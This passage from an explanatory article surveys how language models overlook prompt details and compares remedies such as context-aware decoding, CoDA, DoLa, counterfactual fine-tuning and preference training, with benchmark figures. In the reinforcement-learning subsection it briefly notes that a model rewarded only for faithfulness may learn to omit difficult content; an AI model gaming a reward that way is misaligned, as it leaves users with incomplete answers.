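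Distributional Semantics Tracing also requires the right answer in advance. Someone has to sort the words on the map into those that fit the context and those that don't, and Bhatia and colleagues used the benchmark's answers to decide how many words to keep. The method can help explain a known error but would not by itself discover one.

A map of favoured words also can't fully separate encoding errors from readout errors, because the logit lens shows only which words the readout would favour given a vector. For the riddle, one could train a probe to detect whether a described object can open locks, using many descriptions that don't resemble the riddle. If the probe fails at the last position, that clue was probably lost during encoding or never reached the position where the model answers. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the clue, and patching can then test whether the clue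 affects the answer.

### Without access to the weights

Most people can't inspect the weights of the models they use, but they can still do the first three kinds of tests. A provider's status page is quick to check first. *Model output quality* (2025) confirmed on 12 September that Anthropic had found the causes of the faults described in its postmortem. But the first of these faults had begun on 5 August, so a status page without warnings doesn't prove that everything works.

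Sending the prompt directly to the provider's programming interface leaves out much of what a chat application adds. In April 2026, the changes that had degraded Anthropic's coding tool did not affect its programming interface, so comparing the two would have pointed to the tool as the source of the problem. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, the exact model name, the date and all the settings, along with any code in the response that identifies the provider's current system. Without this record, a user who gets a different answer a month later can't tell whether the model, the software or the random draw has changed.

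Resampling and rewording require only the text of the responses. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so one can check directly whether "piano" was the most likely token or a less likely one that was picked by sampling.

Encoding errors and readout errors are much harder to tell apart without access to the model's internals. One can ask in a new conversation whether the thing in the riddle can open locks. A wrong answer suggests that the model misread the description. A right answer shows that the model can extract the clue when asked about it, but not that it did so while solving the riddle, because the new question changes what the model computes. If an open model makes the same mistake on the original prompt, researchers can inspect its internals, though two models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

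## Can decoding or training make the prompt count for more?

If a model wrongly gives "piano" a higher probability than "locksmith", lowering the temperature makes "piano" even more likely, and truncation doesn't remove it. Contrastive decoding can change the ranking by comparing two sets of scores from the same model and favouring the tokens whose scores rise most from one set to the other.

### With and without the context

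Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding (CAD). Context here means the part of the prompt that should determine the answer, such as a passage. At each step, the model computes one set of logits from the full prompt and another from the prompt without the context. Both runs include the response so far. CAD then scores each token as

score = (1 + α) · z(with context) − α · z(without context)

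This formula is equivalent to z(with) + α · [z(with) − z(without)], so CAD adds the context's effect, scaled by α, to the ordinary logit. With α = 0, CAD is ordinary decoding.

Suppose a prompt states that Egypt has renamed its capital Beirut and then asks for the capital. With invented logits and α = 0.5, CAD works like this:

| | Cairo | Beirut |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the statement | 4.0 | 3.5 |
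| Logit without the statement | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| CAD score | 3.5 | 5.25 |

If these were the only two tokens, Beirut's probability would rise from 38% to 85%. Beirut would rank first with any α above 1/9, because the statement raises Beirut's logit by 3.5 and lowers Cairo's by 1, and Cairo leads by only 0.5.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on two benchmarks where the prompt conflicts with memory. MemoTrap asks for a well-known proverb with a different last word, for example "Better late than" ending in "early". NQ-Swap pairs real questions with passages in which another name replaces the answer. These are the percentages of exactly matching answers, with α = 1:

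| Model | Decoding | MemoTrap | NQ-Swap | Original passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | Ordinary | 25.8 | 9.6 | 23.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | CAD | 50.6 | 37.7 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | Ordinary | 82.0 | 73.0 | 85.5 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters | CAD | 88.7 | 77.1 | 82.5 |

LLaMA-30B, which had no instruction tuning, gained the most. It also improved on the original passages, which state the true answer, so resolving conflicts can't be the only reason it gained. Another possible reason is that CAD produced shorter answers, which are more likely to match the reference answer exactly. FLAN-T5, which is instruction-tuned, gained less and lost 3 points on the original passages. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to FLAN-T5 having seen those questions in training.

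With α = 0.5, CAD also helped with summaries. LLaMA-30B's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set of news articles and from 47.7 to 66.4 on another. In a summary of an Irish actor's obituary, ordinary decoding added an age the article did not mention, and CAD left it out.

### When the context is wrong or adds nothing

CAD raises the score of any token that the context makes more likely, whether or not the token answers the question. Suppose the question about Egypt's capital comes with a passage about the harbour at Alexandria. Cairo's logit is 5 with or without the passage, while Alexandria's rises from 2 to 4.5. Greedy decoding alone still picks Cairo, but adding CAD with α = 0.5 changes the answer to Alexandria, which scores 5.75 to Cairo's 5.

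A similar error can occur when a passage confirms what the model already knows, because the right answer was already likely and the passage adds little to its probability. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) gives the example of a question about who plays Zooey in a film, with a passage that reads "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with ordinary sampling but gave "Zooey Rice" with CAD.

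They tested CAD on six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradict the model's memory and lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it broke 7.1% of the answers that had been correct. With twice the strength, the loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points. FLAN-T5's loss therefore looks less like an exception than Shi and colleagues thought. (Lee and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they chose the strength of every method by the same rule.)

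A decoder could avoid some of this damage by contrasting only when it needs to. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) add a gate that chooses between three options at each token:

1. If the runs with and without the context nearly agree, and the run without it is confident, the gate uses the run without the context.
2. Otherwise, if the run with the context is confident, it uses that run unchanged.
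3. If neither condition holds, it uses a contrastive method.

The third option handled only 1% to 2% of tokens. Removing it hardly changed the results in a small test, so most of the benefit came from choosing which run to trust. Adding the gate to CAD raised accuracy by 26 to 42 points in three models on questions designed to test this choice. The researchers tuned the gate on some of the same questions, which probably inflated these gains, but the gate also helped on a wider set of benchmarks.

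The gate is much less useful when a passage misleads. On 100 questions with distracting passages, Llama-3.1-8B got 50% right without the passage, 29% with it and 31% with the gate. When the runs with and without the passage disagree, the gate tends to follow the passage. But the runs can disagree whether the passage corrects the model's memory or misleads it, so comparing them can't establish which source is right.

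### Contrasting the instruction and the passage separately

Removing a passage from a prompt also means rewriting the instruction that refers to it, so CAD contrasts two things at once. Lee and colleagues separate them in factorized contrastive decoding (FCD). One extra run replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. Another keeps the instruction but substitutes a passage from a different question. The score is

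s = ℓ + γ₁(ℓ − ℓ₁) + γ₂(ℓ − ℓ₂)

where ℓ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, ℓ₁ is its log-probability with the opposite instruction and ℓ₂ with the other passage. The two strengths γ₁ and γ₂ were 1.0 and 0.5.

Replacing the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's answers about 22 times as much as replacing the instruction. But the instruction's effect was more specific to conflicts between the passage and the original fact. When the two agreed, the instruction's effect was 59% smaller, while the passage's effect was only 31% smaller. Strengthening the instruction should therefore do less harm than strengthening the passage when there is no conflict.

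The results confirm this. FCD gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages, nearly as much as CAD, and 0.8 points on ordinary ones. It turned 3.7% of the correct answers on ordinary passages into wrong ones, about half as many as CAD did. The gain on contradictory passages ranged from 1.7 points for the smallest Qwen3 model to 10.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. But generation took 3.1 times as long.

Both methods make a model more faithful to its prompt, which can make it less truthful. When a passage in these benchmarks contradicts the facts, the answer marked correct is the false one the passage gives. Lee and colleagues therefore warn that a system using FCD should check passages from sources it does not control.

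### Searching for the overshadowed word

CAD requires someone to specify which part of the prompt is the context. CoDA, which Zhang and colleagues based on their law of knowledge overshadowing, instead searches for the neglected words. It masks the prompt's tokens one at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without each mask.

For the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", suppose that "Kim Jong Un" has a probability of 60%, or 75% when "singer" is masked. A real singer's name has 10%, or 1% with the mask (treating each name as a single token). The word "singer" has made the right answer ten times as likely, but not likely enough to win. CoDA ranks the candidates by

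log p(token | full prompt) − log p(token | masked prompt)

which gives 2.30 for the singer and −0.22 for Kim Jong Un. This is how CAD would rank them if α were extremely large. Such a strong contrast could promote absurd tokens that happen to become slightly less improbable, so CoDA considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability.

To decide whether a masked word is overshadowed, CoDA adds up the negative log ratios among the plausible tokens. It then adds a bonus for tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt. If the total is positive, CoDA treats the word as overshadowed and applies the contrast.

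The paper's headline gains are 27.9% on its own overshadowing benchmark, 13.1% on MemoTrap and 18.3% on NQ-Swap. They are percentage points over greedy decoding, and each is the largest gain on any task in that benchmark:

| Task | Model | Greedy | DoLa | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing, random tokens | Mistral-7B | 21.6 | 34.6 | 49.5 |
| MemoTrap, proverbs | Llama-2-7B-chat | 28.8 | 32.5 | 41.9 |
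| NQ-Swap | Llama-2-7B-chat | 8.5 | 13.8 | 26.8 |

On the other MemoTrap tasks, CoDA gained between 5.5 and 9.2 points. It also beat three methods based on reasoning or on sampling several answers. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with CAD, which Shi and colleagues had already tested on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap. So it is unclear how much of the gain comes from finding the right word and how much from using any contrast at all.

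The search is also imperfect. CoDA's predictions of which prompts would cause an error were 18% to 53% accurate, depending on the task and model. Masking tokens one by one can require an extra run for every token in the prompt, which takes a lot of computation for a long document. General ability changed little. Scores fell by 1.5 points on the knowledge test MMLU and 1.8 on the common-sense test HellaSwag, and rose slightly on three other tests.

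### Contrasting layers

DoLa, the third method in the table, leaves the prompt alone. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, contrast the model's final layer with an earlier one, using the logit lens to turn the earlier vector into predictions. When a model completes a sentence about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" may be likely at every layer because it is a plausible city, while "Olympia" becomes likely only in the later layers. DoLa scores each token as

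log q(final layer) − log q(earlier layer)

so "Olympia" benefits from its late rise. At each step, the method picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. It keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability, which is the same condition as min-p with b = 0.1. No second run is needed, and *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a slowdown of only 1.24 times.

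On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were both true and informative from 26.9% to 40.8%. For LLaMA-33B, that share rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The larger model had become more willing to answer, with refusals falling from 38.1% to 8.2%. Chuang and colleagues also noticed more repetition in long chains of reasoning, so they added a repetition penalty.

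Other researchers have had mixed results with DoLa. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped on most of their tasks, as the table shows. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found no gain on TruthfulQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best of seven DoLa settings scored 60% on 200 questions, against 61% for greedy decoding, a difference of only two questions. Sun also had to reimplement DoLa because the official code did not support the model. Still, the large gains on the first LLaMA models did not reappear. Asking the model to reason step by step gained 12 points, also on 200 questions.

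*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DoLa and four other remedies on factual errors to which models gave a probability of at least 95%. None removed more than about 8% of these errors while preserving at least 97% of the correct answers. The paper's logit-lens results suggest why DoLa helped so little. In Mistral-7B, the wrong answer's lead stayed near zero through most of the network and grew only in roughly the last 15% of layers. DoLa boosts whatever appears late, so it would boost such an error too.

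For the same reason, DoLa is not really a method for making the prompt count for more. It improves faithfulness if the late layers add information from the prompt, but could reduce it if they add a memorised fact that contradicts the prompt.

### Breaking the correlation in the training data

Decoding methods leave the wrong association in the model. Training on more balanced data could weaken it, because a model gains more from using the distinguishing detail when the rare answer appears more often. The gain is about five times as large when the ratio of common to rare answers is 10 to 1 as when it is 100 to 1.

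The fine-tuning experiments in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper show how far this goes. These are the overshadowing rates for Llama-2-7B:

| Type of question | 100:1 | 10:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of an event | 74.4% | 51.2% |
| Gender | 68.2% | 57.8% |
| Negation | 83.0% | 72.7% |

Reducing the imbalance tenfold helped in every case, but the model still overlooked the rare condition more than half the time. Rebalancing ordinary text is also hard. It would require listing every condition that might overshadow another, which Zhang and colleagues consider intractable. Removing popular examples would discard information, and adding rare ones would mean finding or writing them.

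A more direct approach is to train the model on counterfactual data. For example, if a passage states that Egypt's capital is Beirut and the target answer is "Beirut", the model has to use the passage, because its memory would lead it to answer "Cairo". The risk is that the model learns to rely on every passage, including irrelevant ones.

In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a form of fine-tuning designed to avoid this, using training examples with relevant, contradictory, irrelevant and empty contexts. They compared it with six other ways of changing how models use context, across 11 models. On Natural Questions, which uses passages from Wikipedia, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters performed as well as an unmodified one with 32 billion.

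There was still a cost. Hagström and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of relevant passages that the model followed, and robustness as the share of irrelevant passages that left its answer unchanged. On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.2% for faithfulness and 46.3% for robustness. With a contrastive method designed to resist irrelevant passages, the same model scored 65.9% and 57.6%. Averaged over all types of context, the seven techniques brought almost no net gain on the two more realistic benchmarks. (The robustness score counts an unchanged answer as a success even if it was wrong, so it measures stability rather than accuracy.)

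Simple tests can hide this trade-off. Fine-tuning brought models close to a perfect score on one-sentence false statements but helped much less on realistic passages. A counterfactual data set made only of short invented facts may therefore teach a model to copy a stated answer but not to read a complicated document.

### Rewarding faithful responses

Developers can also train a model on judgements of whole responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example contains a preferred response and a rejected one. For faithfulness, the preferred response could follow the passage and the rejected one could repeat the memorised fact. The loss for such a pair is

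log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where the margin m measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred response. The loss is 0.13 when m is 2 and 0.002 when m is 6, but it never reaches zero, so training can keep widening the margin long after the model has learned which response to prefer.

Huang and colleagues link this kind of training to overconfidence. On 22,267 factual questions, instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many errors with at least 95% confidence as their base versions did. The chat format was partly responsible, since the ratio was between 4 and 14 when both versions received the same bare prompts. Huang and colleagues then capped the margin at a level that depends on the model's uncertainty. In Mistral-7B, this reduced confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO and preserved performance on the reasoning tests they used.

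This was a test of factual recall, so it doesn't show that limiting the margin makes a model more faithful to its prompt. But it does suggest that training a model hard to prefer the passage's answer might also make it just as confident when the passage doesn't contain an answer.

Reinforcement learning can instead score responses that the model generates itself. Minimum risk training, which made unrelated translations less common in Wang and Sennrich's tests, works similarly. If the reward measures only faithfulness, a response can score well by making very few claims. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, for example, the more faithful sentences were also shorter. The reward therefore needs to measure completeness too, or the model may learn to leave out whatever is difficult.

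### Which errors these methods can reach

Contrastive decoding can correct an error only if the relevant words have some effect on the logits. If the model loses a clue during encoding, or keeps it in a part of the final vector that the readout doesn't use, the logits are the same with and without the clue, so their difference is zero and no value of α can help. Training can in principle correct such errors because it changes how the model computes its vectors and logits.

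A shifted threshold is an intermediate case. In the earlier example, "yes" led "no" by 3 logits when it was right and by 2 when it was wrong. If the lead is 2.5 without the context, CAD changes these leads to 3 + 0.5α and 2 − 0.5α. It would correct the wrong answer only if α were above 4, far more than the 0.5 and 1 that Shi and colleagues used.

The altered riddle has no separate passage to remove, but one could replace "and can" with "but can't" and contrast it with the famous version. "Piano" would probably score highly in both, while "locksmith" should score higher in the altered riddle. Lee and colleagues' results on MemoTrap support this kind of replacement. Removing the instruction that names the last word, as CAD would, gained 3.1 points, while replacing the word with one from another example gained 6.0. But someone has to know which words to replace, or use a search like CoDA's to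 find them.

None of these decoding methods can undo a token the model has already written. Once the response contains "A piano", both runs include those words, so the contrast can't remove their influence on the explanation that follows. The methods also need the probabilities of many tokens under at least two prompts or layers, which most hosted models don't provide. Tao and Agrawal could not test their gate on GPT-5.2 for this reason, although distracting passages also made that model's answers worse.

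People who use hosted models can still write a stricter instruction. Lee and colleagues told their six models to follow the passage even if it contradicted what they had learned in training. This required no extra runs and raised scores by 3.4 points on NQ-Swap and 1.2 points on a multiple-choice benchmark with false passages. Adding FCD to the stricter instruction raised them by another 6.5 and 7.3 points, respectively.
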